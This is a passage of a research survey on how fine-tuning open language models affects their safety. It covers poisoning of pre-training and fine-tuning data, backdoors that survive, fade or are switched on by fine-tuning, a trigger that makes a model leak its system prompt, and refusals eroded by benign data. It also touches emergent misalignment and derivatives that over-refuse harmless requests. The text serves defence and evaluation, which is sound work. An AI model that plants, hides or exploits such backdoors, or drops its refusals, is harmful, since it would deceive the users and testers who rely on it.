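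The defence cut the average attack success rates for four parent models from 67–89% to 18–31%, with no noticeable loss in ordinary performance. An attacker who guessed at the secret change had an average success rate of at most 29.9%, even when only the best of ten guesses was counted.

This result is surprising because, before fine-tuning, the disguised model answers every prompt exactly as the parent does, including jailbreaks. The protection must therefore come from a difference in how fine-tuning changes the model. Shuffling the units shouldn't cause that, because standard training methods treat a unit the same way wherever it sits. Rescaling could, since it alters how much each training step affects the model's behaviour. Whether rescaling can account for such a large drop after one light pass of training deserves an independent check. The method also depends on secrecy. Someone who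 obtains the derivative's weights can estimate the change, so a company that uploads its derivative to a hub gets little protection.

### How a backdoor gets into the parent

Unlike a jailbreak weakness, a backdoor exists only if someone plants it. Outsiders can do this through the pre-training data, because anyone can publish a web page that may end up in it.

Researchers used to measure this kind of poisoning as a percentage of the training data. An attacker who must poison a fixed percentage needs more text as datasets grow. In a dataset of 260 billion tokens, 0.1% is 260 million tokens. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether an attack's success depends on this percentage.

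The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch. Each model received about 20 tokens of text per weight, a common rule for making the best use of a fixed amount of computing. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents among the clean ones. The poisoned documents taught the model to produce gibberish after a trigger. The researchers also trained the two smaller models on half and twice the usual amount of text, and ran every combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

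The backdoor was measured by how much the trigger increased the perplexity of the model's output. Perplexity is e raised to the average loss per token, so it is 1 for text the model considers certain and rises as the text becomes less probable. An increase of 50 corresponds to visibly damaged text. With 250 poisoned documents, the increase was above 200 for every model size, but the attack failed with 100.

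Those 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text, yet it learned the backdoor at a similar stage of training. This fits the earlier formula. Clean documents without the trigger may have almost no effect on the backdoor, however many are added. Souly and colleagues also point out that larger models can learn from fewer examples.

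The finding has limits. The researchers chose gibberish because they could measure it during pre-training, but an attacker would want a more useful behaviour. They found the same pattern with a backdoor that switches the output from English to German, planted by resuming the training of an existing model, but that behaviour is simple too. Developers also now train small models on far more text than the rule suggests. The 8-billion-weight model in the earlier compute example received 15 trillion tokens, or 1,875 per weight. The experiment used at most 40 per weight, and reached that only for its two smallest models.

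A poisoned base model usually goes through instruction and safety training before anyone downloads it. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) tested whether the effects of poisoning last through that training in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*. They trained models with 600 million to 7 billion weights on poisoned text, then turned them into chat assistants. The poisoned text was meant to make the models produce gibberish, state false beliefs, comply with harmful requests or reveal the prompt. When 0.1% of the pre-training data was poisoned, three of these four attacks still had a measurable effect on the finished assistants. The gibberish attack persisted at 0.001%.

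Neither experiment shows that 250 web pages can plant a lasting backdoor in any assistant. Souly and colleagues tested their pre-training backdoors only through further pre-training on clean data. Zhang and colleagues tested whether backdoors survive fine-tuning, but they used more poisoned text. Even 0.001% of their 260 billion tokens is 2.6 million tokens, about six times as much as Souly and colleagues used. The gap in the amount of text is fairly small for backdoors that produce gibberish and much wider for the behaviours that would interest most attackers.

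### Backdoors that persist

An attacker who uploads a pre-trained model doesn't need to poison web data. Kurita and colleagues were already studying this threat in 2020, under the name weight poisoning. According to *Watch your steps* (Gloaguen et al., 2025), this line of research aimed to create a trigger that still works after an unsuspecting user fine-tunes the model.

*Sleeper Agents*, by Hubinger and colleagues (2024), drew wide attention to backdoors that survive further training. They planted backdoors that made a model print a hateful phrase or write vulnerable code, then tried to remove the behaviour through more training. According to Lin and colleagues, harmless fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training that rewards good answers) and training on deliberately provocative prompts had little or no effect.

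*MetaBackdoor* (Wen, Russinovich and colleagues, 2026), a more recent example, uses the length of the input as a trigger, which no text filter can find. A language model receives information about the positions of its tokens so that it can use their order, and this information also indicates roughly how long the input is. The researchers used a programming dataset to plant a backdoor that makes the model reveal its system prompt, the service operator's hidden instructions, once the input passes a certain length. The model leaked the prompt in every trial when the input was a few tokens over that length.

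They then fine-tuned the model on an unrelated task, sorting news articles by topic. The backdoor's success rate fell to about 40%. The model sorted 91.55% of articles correctly, compared with 91.68% for a model fine-tuned from a clean parent, so checking its accuracy alone would not have revealed the backdoor.

A fall to 40% is a real reduction, but it may not help the user much. If each attempt independently had a 40% chance of success, an attacker with access to the service would have a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts.

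Clean data probably won't contain a rare trigger phrase by accident, but if the trigger is length, it can easily contain long documents that match, and their correct answers contradict the backdoor. Wen and colleagues tested the effect by mixing such documents into the poisoned training data. With 100 of them, a backdoor that responded to one exact length fell to 78% success, while one that responded to any length above a threshold stayed at 95%. This suggests that a few accidental matches with a broad trigger won't remove the backdoor. However, these documents were part of the original poisoned training, so the test doesn't show what they would do in later fine-tuning.

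### Backdoors that fade

Lin and colleagues got the opposite result when they tested whether a backdoor could make a model reproduce a long string exactly, such as an encryption key the attacker knows. If a programmer used the model's code, the attacker could read whatever that code encrypted.

Researchers fine-tuned Gemini Nano, a Google model with 1.8 billion weights, using LoRA on 1,000 programming examples. A fifth of the examples paired the same trigger request with an answer containing the attacker's key. With adapters of rank 32 or 64, the model reproduced keys of up to 100 characters in full, but only fragments of longer ones.

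After further fine-tuning on clean programming examples, no part of any key appeared in the output. The planted answer had become very unlikely, rather than just slightly less likely than another answer. For a 100-character key at rank 32, its perplexity was 1.04 before the clean training, which means that the model gave each correct token a probability of about 96% on average. Afterwards the perplexity was 1,240, or less than 0.1% per token.

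This happened even though the clean dataset did not contain the trigger with a corrected answer. But the trigger looked like an ordinary programming request, and the clean data was programming requests with ordinary answers. The two may well have conflicted, which is the formula's condition for fading. The runs also made up to 100 passes through the data, compared with a single pass in Tan and colleagues' main experiment.

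A planted exact key is also fragile, because one wrong character makes it useless, whereas a model can comply with a harmful request in thousands of wordings. Lin and colleagues note that their measure of success was stricter than the one in *Sleeper Agents*, which counted any code with a vulnerability. A backdoor could therefore weaken equally in both experiments but appear to vanish in theirs and survive in *Sleeper Agents*. The difference in measures can't be the whole explanation, given how far the perplexity rose.

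Souly and colleagues saw a slower decline in their language-switching backdoor's success rate as they continued training on clean text for at least 1,700 steps. They had planted the backdoor using three different mixtures of clean and poisoned text. All three versions worked almost perfectly at first but declined at different speeds. One dropped faster than another initially but was the stronger of the two after 3,000 steps. So neither a backdoor's strength at release nor its early rate of decline reliably predicts how long it will last.

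### Backdoors that fine-tuning switches on

Even thorough testing of a pre-trained model can miss a flaw that appears only after fine-tuning. Gloaguen and colleagues designed an attack that exploits this. The attacker releases a model that behaves normally and has no trigger phrase for a tester to find. When a user fine-tunes it, the fine-tuning triggers the harmful behaviour, so the attacker doesn't have to send the model anything.

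The method borrows from meta-learning, a group of techniques that prepare a model to learn new tasks quickly. While building the parent, the attacker simulates a user's fine-tuning and checks how the resulting model behaves. The attacker then adjusts the parent so that it behaves well before the simulated training but badly after it. In terms of the formula, the attacker is searching for weights at which training on ordinary data also moves the model toward the harmful behaviour, so that the user's own fine-tuning produces that behaviour.

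The attacker has to guess how users will train the model, but Gloaguen and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning on any dataset is likely to activate the planted behaviour. They tested the attack with different learning rates, datasets, random starting points and optimisers (the rules that turn gradients into changes to the weights), and also with LoRA. They ran these tests because other researchers have also used meta-learning, to make models that resist harmful fine-tuning, and they note that those defences often break when the user changes the training settings.

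Li and colleagues note in their survey that the experiments used models with no more than 3 billion weights, and that the attack was weaker when the user's task conflicted with the planted behaviour. Repeatedly simulating fine-tuning also takes more computation as models grow. The attack is therefore better established for small models, but these are also the models that individuals and small companies can most easily afford to fine-tune.

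Even with these limits, it undermines the common arrangement in which one team approves a parent model and other teams then fine-tune it as they like. Accurate tests of the parent may still miss the flaw, because the harmful behaviour doesn't exist until the model is fine-tuned.

### What decides the outcome

The relation between the later training data and the trigger affects whether a backdoor survives, but similarity alone doesn't predict the outcome. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, the later task had nothing to do with the backdoor, which partly survived. In Lin and colleagues' experiment, both involved programming, and the backdoor disappeared. But the backdoor in *Sleeper Agents* survived safety training that was, by Lin and colleagues' account, closer to the planted behaviour than their own clean data was. Fine-tuning on data that resembles a suspected trigger therefore won't necessarily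 remove the backdoor. How similar two prompts look to a person doesn't reliably show whether they depend on the same weights.

The attacker's preparation probably matters more. Lin and colleagues added examples to a dataset and made no effort to protect the backdoor from later training, while Gloaguen and colleagues built later training into the attack from the start. If a backdoor fades when nobody tried to make it last, that is weak evidence that fine-tuning would remove one whose maker tested it against likely fine-tuning runs before uploading the model.

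The choice of parent model also matters. Li and colleagues found that attacks which edit weights directly are less effective on newer open models. They also found that a backdoor meant to carry over from one language to others failed completely on models with 1 to 4 billion parameters, although earlier work had reported near-perfect results on larger models.

A user controls the data and the length of the fine-tuning run, but doesn't know a backdoor's trigger, the planted behaviour or how the attacker prepared the backdoor. The user therefore can't predict how much a given run will weaken it. Longer training on varied data seems more likely to disturb a backdoor than a short run on a narrow task, but it is also more likely to disturb things the user wants to keep, including the model's refusals.

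### How far laboratory backdoors represent real ones

Laboratory experiments exaggerate the threat in some ways. Researchers often have more control than a real attacker could expect, as when Lin and colleagues filled a fifth of a dataset with copies of a single poisoned example. Most of the models they test are small. The planted behaviours tend to be crude because crude behaviours are easy to count, and subtle ones that survive later training may be harder to plant.

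Published experiments also understate the risk from backdoors that survive fine-tuning. A researcher usually plants a backdoor, fine-tunes the model and reports the result. An attacker can repeat the process a hundred times and upload only the version whose backdoor best survived fine-tuning. Researchers know the trigger, so they can measure that a backdoor still works 40% of the time. A user who ran the same number of tests without knowing the trigger would probably not notice the backdoor.

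Many experiments include only one round of later training, but a model produced by several generations of fine-tuning has been through more. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) uses a more realistic sequence. The researchers plant a backdoor through a dataset of film reviews, then fine-tune the model on a clean copy of the same dataset, followed by programming and mathematics. The attacker does not control and cannot predict what the user does. This kind of test can distinguish a backdoor that survives deliberate cleaning from one that survives only because the later training was unrelated to it.

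Tan and colleagues looked for inherited jailbreaks using models as their developers had released them and ordinary public datasets. The weaknesses they found were unintentional, so the evidence doesn't depend on a hypothetical attacker tampering with the parent model. Their eight main parent models date from 2023 or 2024, so the exact rates may not apply to current models. Still, a company that fine-tunes an open model has good reason to try the parent's known jailbreaks on its own version before release, and the test requires few resources.

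## How ordinary fine-tuning weakens safety training

Fine-tuning can pass on a parent model's weaknesses and also remove some of its protections. It changes the same weights that safety training adjusted, so even without an attacker, a company that trains on clean, useful data may end up with a model that refuses fewer harmful requests. Li and colleagues call this safety alignment drift, a term that also covers the opposite change, in which a model starts refusing harmless requests. Published models show both.

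### The experiments of 2023

Qi and colleagues drew wide attention to the problem in 2023 with *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* They fine-tuned models on three kinds of data. The first paired harmful requests with answers that complied. The second used identity shifting, which trains the model to describe itself as an agent that obeys every request. The third was ordinary instruction data, including Alpaca and Dolly, two public collections of general questions and tasks with answers.

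*Learning to Stay Safe* (Goel, Maji and Mazumder, 2026) reports that as few as 10 to 100 harmful examples could badly damage a model's refusals while leaving its general abilities intact. Ordinary instruction data removed only part of the protection. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7b-Chat both gave more harmful answers on average after Qi and colleagues trained them on two such datasets, Alpaca and Dolly. This result is more worrying for most companies, because a fine-tuning service can scan a customer's file for harmful text, but a scan of ordinary instruction data will find little or nothing to remove.

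Goel and colleagues ran similar tests on five newer open models with about 3 to 8 billion weights. Before fine-tuning, the models complied with 0.3% to 9% of harmful requests. After 20 passes through 300 harmful examples, they complied with 96% to 97%. Identity shifting did much less damage. After 20 passes through 100 examples, the models complied with 4% to 23%. Li and colleagues also found that benign examples alone can compromise the safety training of instruct models.

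### Why harmless examples can weaken refusals

Researchers have proposed several explanations, and more than one may be right. The first concerns the opening of an answer. A model writes one token at a time, so the probability of a whole answer is a product:

p(answer | request) = p(t₁ | request) × p(t₂ | request, t₁) × p(t₃ | request, t₁, t₂) × …

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi et al., 2025) argues that safety training mostly affects the first few tokens of an answer. The model learns to open with words such as "I can't help", and the rest of the refusal follows from them. If the answer opens by agreeing, safety training has much less influence on what comes next. Nearly all ordinary fine-tuning examples open by answering the question, so training on them makes the model more likely to open this way in general. This would explain why so little data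 is enough to weaken safety training, since only a few probabilities have to change. The explanation also fits identity shifting, because Goel and colleagues' examples trained the models to begin every answer by agreeing.

Other researchers have looked at how far training moves the model itself. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, made two altered versions of a model, one trained further on comparisons that favour safe answers and one fine-tuned on harmful answers. Subtracting the original weights from each version gave them a safety direction and a danger direction. They then fine-tuned the original model on ordinary data and measured how far it had moved along each direction after every step:

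movement at step t = (θₜ − θ₀) · V / ‖V‖

θ₀ contains all the model's original weights, θₜ contains the weights after t training steps, and V is one of the two directions. The experiment fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, on 5,000 examples from the Dolly dataset. The weights moved steadily along the danger direction and hardly at all along the safety direction. Meanwhile, the safety score that another model gave the fine-tuned model's answers fell from about 5 to below 1.

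The weights moved quickly at first, by about 6 units along the danger direction, while the score dropped only from 5 to 4. Their movement then slowed, and the score collapsed. Wang and colleagues take this as support for the idea of a safety basin, a region around the original weights where the model still refuses harmful requests. If they are right, a good score partway through training is weak evidence that the finished model is safe.

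They also moved the original weights along each direction without any training. Safety fell along the danger direction and rose along the safety direction, so the directions do affect behaviour. However, the danger direction came from training on questions and answers, which is also how the model learned from Dolly, while the safety direction came from a different procedure. Some of the shared movement could therefore reflect the training procedure rather than anything harmful.

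A third explanation is the similarity between the fine-tuning data and the safety training data. Hsiung and colleagues (2026) found that guardrails weaken more when the two are alike. Based on the gradient formula for backdoors, the reason may be that similar examples are more likely to depend on the same weights. A harmless file of questions about medicine doses might therefore weaken refusals more than a file of news headlines to sort. Format may matter too. Fraser and colleagues cite work by He and colleagues in which benign examples containing lists, bullet points or mathematics did the most damage to safety.

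As a control, Fraser and colleagues kept the questions from Alpaca and Dolly but replaced the original answers with answers from the model they were about to train. Harmful compliance then rose far less. With the Dolly questions, the model became slightly safer after one pass, though it ended slightly less safe than it began. Both versions used the same training method, so the damage came mainly from the datasets' original answers. All three explanations are compatible with this result, because a model's own answers have familiar openings and training on them changes the weights little.

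The control also suggests that, as a precaution, a company could keep the parent model's wording in the training file where its answers are already good enough, and write new answers only for what the model needs to learn.

### Narrow training with broad effects

Fine-tuning can also change a model's behavior beyond the requests that safety training was meant to cover. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model to write insecure code, and it then gave misaligned answers to questions unrelated to code.

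Fraser and colleagues place this between benign and adversarial fine-tuning, because the training data was harmful in only one narrow way. A company could assemble such data without meaning to. Programmers often write insecure code by accident, so a file of real code will contain some, although probably a much smaller share than in an experiment designed around it.

Ordinary safety tests may not detect the change, because most measure how often a model refuses harmful requests. A model could pass them and still give bad advice in reply to innocent questions. Someone who fine-tunes a model on code therefore has reason to read a sample of its answers on other subjects too.

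### What happened to published models

Laboratory fine-tuning experiments don't show how often published models lose safety. In *Safety Direction Adapter*, Han and Takahashi (2026) tested models that other people had uploaded to Hugging Face. They picked four parent models with many derivatives from text models of 1 to 2 billion weights released since September 2024. The four had 2,688 tagged fine-tunes and adapters in total. A keyword filter reduced these to 1,298, and a language model then checked whether each model card described the task, training method, dataset and any safety measures. It found safety information on only 147 cards.

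Han and Takahashi then hand-picked models from the better-documented ones to cover a variety of tasks and methods, deliberately including some whose makers had set out to weaken refusals. They kept two families for the main study: Meta's Llama-3.2-1B, with eight models to compare against the instruct version, and Alibaba's Qwen3-1.7B, with four. The sample is too small and selective to give a rate for the whole hub.

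The test used 15 public benchmarks with 12,538 prompts. Five benchmarks measured resistance to harmful requests and jailbreaks, and five measured resistance to requests for help with cyberattacks. Three measured how often the model accepts harmless requests that sound alarming, and two measured general knowledge and reasoning. Han and Takahashi reserved about 40% of the prompts for scoring and used the rest to build a repair method. Every score runs from 0 to 100, and higher is better.

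The table gives each model's difference from the instruct version in points, so a minus sign means a worse result.

| Model | Purpose | Safety | Cyber | Harmless requests accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | Base version, no instruction training | −17.5 | −34.5 | +3.5 |
| Aegis-SFT-DPO | Conversation, using a content-safety dataset | −14.2 | −29.9 | −0.8 |
| Instruct-v2-FC | Calling software functions | −5.7 | +4.3 | −1.7 |
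| code-instruct | Programming | −3.1 | −2.1 | +12.6 |
| CyberXP_Agent | Assessing cyber threats | −2.0 | +16.2 | +10.3 |
| Abliterated | Removing refusals | −1.9 | +0.7 | −2.0 |
| APIGen-FC | Calling software functions | −1.1 | −4.9 | −0.9 |
| Vikhr-Instruct | Following instructions | +6.2 | +11.6 | −0.5 |
| *Llama average* | | −4.9 | −4.8 | +2.6 |
| Sushi-Coder | Programming | −13.5 | −15.8 | −9.0 |
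| hh_harmful | Instructions, using data labelled harmful | −2.7 | +2.9 | −18.6 |
| DynaGuard | Checking text against rules | +0.5 | −4.3 | −23.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B-FC | Using tools | +18.5 | +8.2 | −29.7 |
| *Qwen average* | | +0.7 | −2.3 | −20.1 |

The average safety loss of 4.9 points for Llama includes Meta's base version, which isn't a fine-tune of the instruct model and never had its safety training. Without the base version, the average loss is 3.1 points.

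Two more models may not belong in the comparison. Han and Takahashi measured how far one table of weights in each model differs from the same table in the instruct version. The difference is 18.3% for the base version, Aegis-SFT-DPO and code-instruct, and at most 3.8% for the other Llama derivatives. This suggests that Aegis-SFT-DPO and code-instruct started from the base version. If so, they never had Meta's safety training for fine-tuning to remove. The remaining five models lost 0.9 points on average, and one became clearly safer. Their average cyber score rose.

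The Llama results are much weaker evidence that fine-tuning erodes safety than the headline average suggests. They may be due more to uploaders who start from a base model and never match the developer's safety training. For a buyer, a model with weak refusals is a problem whichever version it was fine-tuned from.

The Abliterated model's maker tried to remove its refusals, yet the model scored only 1.9 points lower for safety than the instruct model. Either the edit barely worked or the benchmarks missed most of its effect. The instruct model scored only 55.8 for safety, so it did badly on many of the prompts before anyone changed it. Han and Takahashi also gave every model the same instructions to refuse unsafe requests, and the safety losses might be larger in an application without them.

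The Qwen derivatives were no less safe on average, but they accepted far fewer harmless requests. Qwen3-1.7B-FC's safety score rose by 18.5 points while its score for accepting harmless requests fell by 29.7, which suggests that it refuses more requests of all kinds. DynaGuard is designed to judge whether text breaks a set of rules, so its poor score as a general assistant may not matter to its users. Sushi-Coder's results are harder to excuse, since it became worse on every measure. General knowledge scores also fell by more than 9 points on average in both families, although the Llama instruct model started at only 16.9.

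Han and Takahashi ran a smaller test on four derivatives each of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3.5-27B. The average safety score rose by 1.4 points for the Llama derivatives and fell by 2.3 for the Qwen derivatives. But the Llama derivatives lost 8.4 points on the cyber tests, while the larger Qwen derivatives hardly changed.

A buyer also could not reliably predict these changes without running the tests. A model's stated purpose was a poor guide, as the two programming models show. Han and Takahashi also compared each derivative's refusal direction with that of its instruct model. The refusal direction is the difference between a model's average hidden states for harmful and harmless prompts. Among the 12 small models, the similarity of the two directions was only weakly correlated with the overall loss (rank correlation about −0.23). Sushi-Coder's direction was almost identical to its instruct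 model's.

### How noisy the measurements are

Fraser and colleagues object that researchers often compare safety scores without knowing how much those scores vary by chance. They fine-tuned models from the Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B families on versions of Alpaca and Dolly with 14,624 examples each. They repeated every run five times, changing only the random seed, which controls the chance elements of training, and saved the model after each of five passes through the data. Together with the runs on self-written answers, this produced 150 models.

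The researchers then gave each model 440 harmful requests from the SORRY-Bench benchmark, and a classifier judged whether it complied with each one. They tested the models at two temperatures, a setting that controls how random the choice of each token is. At 0 the model always picks the most probable token, and at 0.7 it sometimes picks others.

Compliance rose after fine-tuning for every combination of model and dataset, but by varying amounts. After four passes through Dolly, at a temperature of 0.7, two Llama models whose training differed only in the seed complied with 73% and 82% of the requests. Results also varied between repeated tests of a single model, generally more after fine-tuning than before. The higher temperature raised average compliance for the Llama models but made no clear difference for Mistral. Even for Llama, the ranges overlapped enough that a researcher with one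 model at each temperature might have concluded that the higher temperature lowered compliance.

Small differences mean little on a test of 440 requests. If a model complies with 78% of them and each answer is independent, the standard error is √(0.78 × 0.22 / 440), or about 2 points. The standard error of the difference between two such models is nearly 3 points, so a gap of 4 points in a single comparison could easily be chance, even before accounting for the effect of the random seed.

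The score also counts all compliant answers equally, however harmful they are. Fraser and colleagues measured the toxicity of answers to requests for hate speech and found that training on Dolly made Mistral's answers more toxic on average. The Llama model complied more often after the same training, but the toxicity of its answers changed much less. Some answers counted as compliant were essentially harmless.

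Noise cannot plausibly explain the largest effects, such as a rise from under 10% to 97% after training on harmful examples. Several groups using different models and tests have also found that benign data can weaken refusals. The effect of longer training is much less certain. Qi and colleagues saw slightly less harmful behaviour after five passes through the data than after one, while Lyu and colleagues saw more as training continued. In Fraser and colleagues' runs, harmful behaviour either rose or stayed level.

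Their own experiment also has a weakness. They describe both open models as instruction-tuned, but they link to the versions without instruction training. If they used those versions, the models had little safety training to lose and may partly have learned to answer requests of any kind. The finding about noise would still hold, but their result would be poor evidence that fine-tuning makes models refuse less. Wang and colleagues' experiment would be better evidence, since it started from a model with a high safety score.

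The objection affects the audit of published models differently. A buyer has one finished file and doesn't need to know how another seed would have performed. The noise that matters is in the test, and Han and Takahashi's scoring is a concern here. Three language models judged each answer, and the majority decided. In a check of 275,966 answers, all three agreed only 22.4% of the time. Three judges choosing between the two labels by coin flip would all agree 25% of the time. The judges evidently applied different standards, though they were not guessing at random.

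Han and Takahashi also compared a sample of the majority decisions with those of a separate AI judge. The decisions matched on 79% of answers in one safety benchmark but only 53% in one cyber benchmark. Both researchers acknowledge that the sizes of the differences they report are only approximate. The losses of one or two points in the table therefore mean very little, and the cyber results need particular caution.

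### Protecting refusals during training

The simplest remedy is to add harmful requests with suitable refusals to the fine-tuning data. The loss then rises whenever training makes those refusals less likely, which counteracts the drift. This protects best against requests similar to the added ones. Tan and colleagues found that it gave only limited protection against jailbreaks inherited from the parent model. Too many refusals may also teach the model to reject harmless requests.

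Training on safety data doesn't guarantee a safe model. Aegis-SFT-DPO was trained on a content-safety dataset but still scored 14 points below Meta's instruct version. If it started from the base model, training on that dataset closed only about 3 points of the 17-point gap between the base and instruct versions.

A company can also remove the riskiest examples before training. Wang and colleagues calculate how one training step on each example would change the weights, then score the example by how closely that change follows the danger direction minus how closely it follows the safety direction. Under their approximation, an example scores high if the harmful version of the model is more likely to give the example's answer than the original is, by a wider margin than the safe version is. The method can flag examples that a text filter would miss. They report that it works across three models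 and two datasets, but the company first has to train a harmful model to find the danger direction.

Other methods limit how far the model's behaviour can move. Goel and colleagues add a penalty to the usual loss:

total loss = (1 − β) × task loss + β × KL

KL, short for Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new model's token probabilities have moved from the original model's. It is zero when they are identical. A large β holds the model close to the original, and a small one lets it learn the task more freely. Many existing methods fix β in advance. Goel and colleagues adjust it during training:

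β = β_min + (β_max − β_min) × s

The risk score s runs from 0 to 1, and a high score tightens the limit. The score comes either from another language model that reads the answers or from a simple classifier that reads the model's hidden states before the model writes anything.

Goel and colleagues tested the method by training five models on 300 harmful examples. Without a defence, the models then complied with 96% to 97% of harmful requests. A fixed penalty reduced this to between 4% and 14%, and the adjustable one to between 2% and 9%. Three earlier defences did much worse. Vaccine, which prepares a model in advance to withstand drift, left compliance at 86% to 89%. LISA, which alternates between safety data and the user's data, left it at 63% to 69%. Antidote, which removes weights after training, left it at 59% to 64%.

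A fixed penalty gives most of the protection that the adjustable one does. Averaged over five benchmarks, where 1 is the worst possible score, the models scored 0.629 without a defence, 0.089 with a fixed penalty and 0.065 with the adjustable one. The difference between the two penalties is small enough that Fraser and colleagues' warning about noise applies.

This test also differs from ordinary fine-tuning because every example is harmful, so a defence can succeed by preventing the model from learning anything. A company with clean data wants the model to learn its task and keep its refusals. Goel and colleagues report that their method also preserves safety with benign data while keeping task performance competitive. But the risk score may not help there. Harmless examples should receive low scores, so the penalty would be weakest on the data that causes unintended drift. The minimum value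 of β might then provide most of the protection.

A provider that both fine-tunes and serves a model can add its own safety measures. When Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini through OpenAI's public service, the resulting model complied with harmful requests less often than the original. They found a reference to a safety evaluation in the service's log and suspect that OpenAI intervened either during training or when the model answered. Outsiders can't tell which, or whether the same would happen with another provider.

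### Repairing a finished model

Someone who downloads a fine-tuned model can't go back and change how its maker trained it. Han and Takahashi designed a patch for this situation, which requires no further training. They take the parent's instruct version and record its hidden states as it reads harmful prompts and harmless ones. In each layer, the average for harmful prompts minus the average for harmless prompts gives a direction, v, which they scale to length 1. They then change certain tables of weights in the derivative:

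W′ = W + λv(vᵀW)

If W turns an input x into an output y, the patched table gives y + λ(v · y)v. The part of y along v grows by a factor of 1 + λ, and the rest stays the same. With λ = 0.2, which Han and Takahashi used for the smaller models, the patch strengthens the signal associated with harmful prompts by 20%. The correction has rank 1, so it fits in a tiny LoRA adapter, and one adapter can serve every derivative of the same parent. Finding the directions for a small model takes a minute or two on a single older processor.

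The table gives the average change in points when they applied the patch.

| Derivatives of | Safety | Cyber | Harmless requests accepted | General | Average of the four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | +8.5 | +2.9 | −2.1 | 0.0 | +2.3 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | +3.5 | +9.0 | −1.9 | +0.7 | +2.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +1.3 | +3.9 | −4.4 | +1.6 | +0.6 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | +5.6 | +3.1 | −7.6 | −2.5 | −0.4 |

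The patch made the Llama-3.2-1B derivatives safer than their instruct model, but recovered only about 55% of their overall loss. It made three of the eight worse overall, including Vikhr-Instruct, which had already been safer than the instruct model. The largest models lost more from rejecting harmless requests than they gained in safety.

The trade-off is clearer in stronger versions of the patch. One raised the small Qwen models' cyber score by 26.8 points, but their score for accepting harmless requests fell from 26.3 to 4.6. At that level the models refuse nearly everything, so few users would value the added safety.

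On the Llama-3.2-1B derivatives, RESTA, an older repair method that adds a correction to all the weights, matched the new patch's overall gain. It raised safety by 5.9 points and slightly increased the share of harmless requests accepted. SafetyLock, an older method that changes hidden states while the model runs, did worse than the patch. It raised safety by 5.8 points but lowered acceptance of harmless requests by 13.8 points.

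The patch's effect depends on which harmless prompts are used. Han and Takahashi originally used alarming-sounding prompts and knowledge questions, and the patch pushed the model away from behaving well on both. When they used ordinary Alpaca instructions instead, the patch raised Vikhr-Instruct's acceptance of harmless requests by 1.2 points rather than lowering it by 4.8. In a similar test on hh_harmful, a loss of 4.2 points became a gain of 4.5, but the safety gain fell from 4.6 points to 1.6.

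Disagreement between the judges makes even the main safety gain uncertain. For the Llama-3.2-1B derivatives, safety improved by 8.5 points according to the majority decision and 12.1 according to the Qwen judge alone, but fell by 0.1 according to the Llama and Gemma judges individually. The single-judge figures leave out two of the eight models. The patch may well work, but measuring how well would require people to grade a good sample of the answers. Han and Takahashi also built and tested the patch with prompts from the same benchmarks, and they did not try jailbreaks designed to defeat it.

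Li and colleagues found in experiments that a defence built for one stage of fine-tuning rarely works against attacks at another. For example, a patch that restores refusals may leave a backdoor in place. Reversing the patch's sign also weakens refusals, so Han and Takahashi plan to review the adapters for possible misuse before releasing them.

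## Attacks planted through fine-tuning data, adapters and modified copies

An attacker can compromise a sound model after its developer releases it and before a company runs it. In their survey, Li and colleagues sort attackers by what they can reach: the training examples, the weights, an adapter they publish themselves, or the upload form of a fine-tuning service. Most published work assumes an attacker who can reach only the training examples. Outsiders can also alter a model when it is merged, converted to another format or quantised.

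### Poisoned training examples

Most companies get at least some of their fine-tuning examples from contractors, annotators or public datasets, and any of these suppliers could add examples that teach the model a backdoor. Tan, Huang and Li (2025), in *The 'Sure' Trap*, measured how many such examples it takes. They fine-tuned two Llama models, with 1 and 8 billion weights, and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on datasets of 1,000 to 10,000 examples, of which 5 to 250 were poisoned. The backdoor was meant to make a model comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger word.

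The attack's success rate rose steeply up to about 50 poisoned examples, then levelled off at no more than roughly 80%. That threshold barely changed with the size of the dataset or the Llama model. GPT-3.5 Turbo learned to react to the trigger but mostly wrote nothing harmful, so poisoned examples can plant a trigger without making the output harmful. The training sets also contained an equal number of related examples without the trigger. If the attacker has to supply those too, the attack needs closer to 100 examples.

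Less poisoned data can be enough to plant a milder behaviour that safety training does not resist, such as mentioning a brand name in answers about a certain company. In *LoRA-as-an-Attack! Piercing LLM Safety Under The Share-and-Play Scenario*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024) found that poisoned examples equal to 1% or 2% of the original training data were enough for this kind of behaviour. For an adapter trained on about 800 maths problems, that is 8 to 16 examples.

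The pre-training backdoors of Souly and colleagues took 250 documents with about 420,000 tokens in total, while fifty fine-tuning examples of 100 tokens each would contain 5,000. Either amount is easy to write, and the bigger difference is access. Anyone can publish a web page, but it may never reach the training data. To poison fine-tuning, an attacker has to get examples into one company's dataset. Those examples arrive in the last stage of training, so no later training weakens the backdoor. The attack affects only the models trained on that dataset, whereas a backdoor in a pre-trained model can pass to every model derived from it.

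The company has to trust everyone who wrote, labelled or handled an example. It could read the data, but the same number of poisoned examples is harder to find in a larger dataset. If 50 of 1,000 examples are poisoned, a reviewer who reads 100 at random has a chance of over 99% of seeing at least one. If 50 of 10,000 are poisoned, the chance falls to about 39% (1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰), and the reviewer still has to recognise the example as poisoned. After training, the model would do its job normally until somebody used the trigger. Both groups of researchers poisoned their own data, so their results show how many poisoned examples an attacker would need, but not how often anyone tries.

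### Adapters that change an untouched parent

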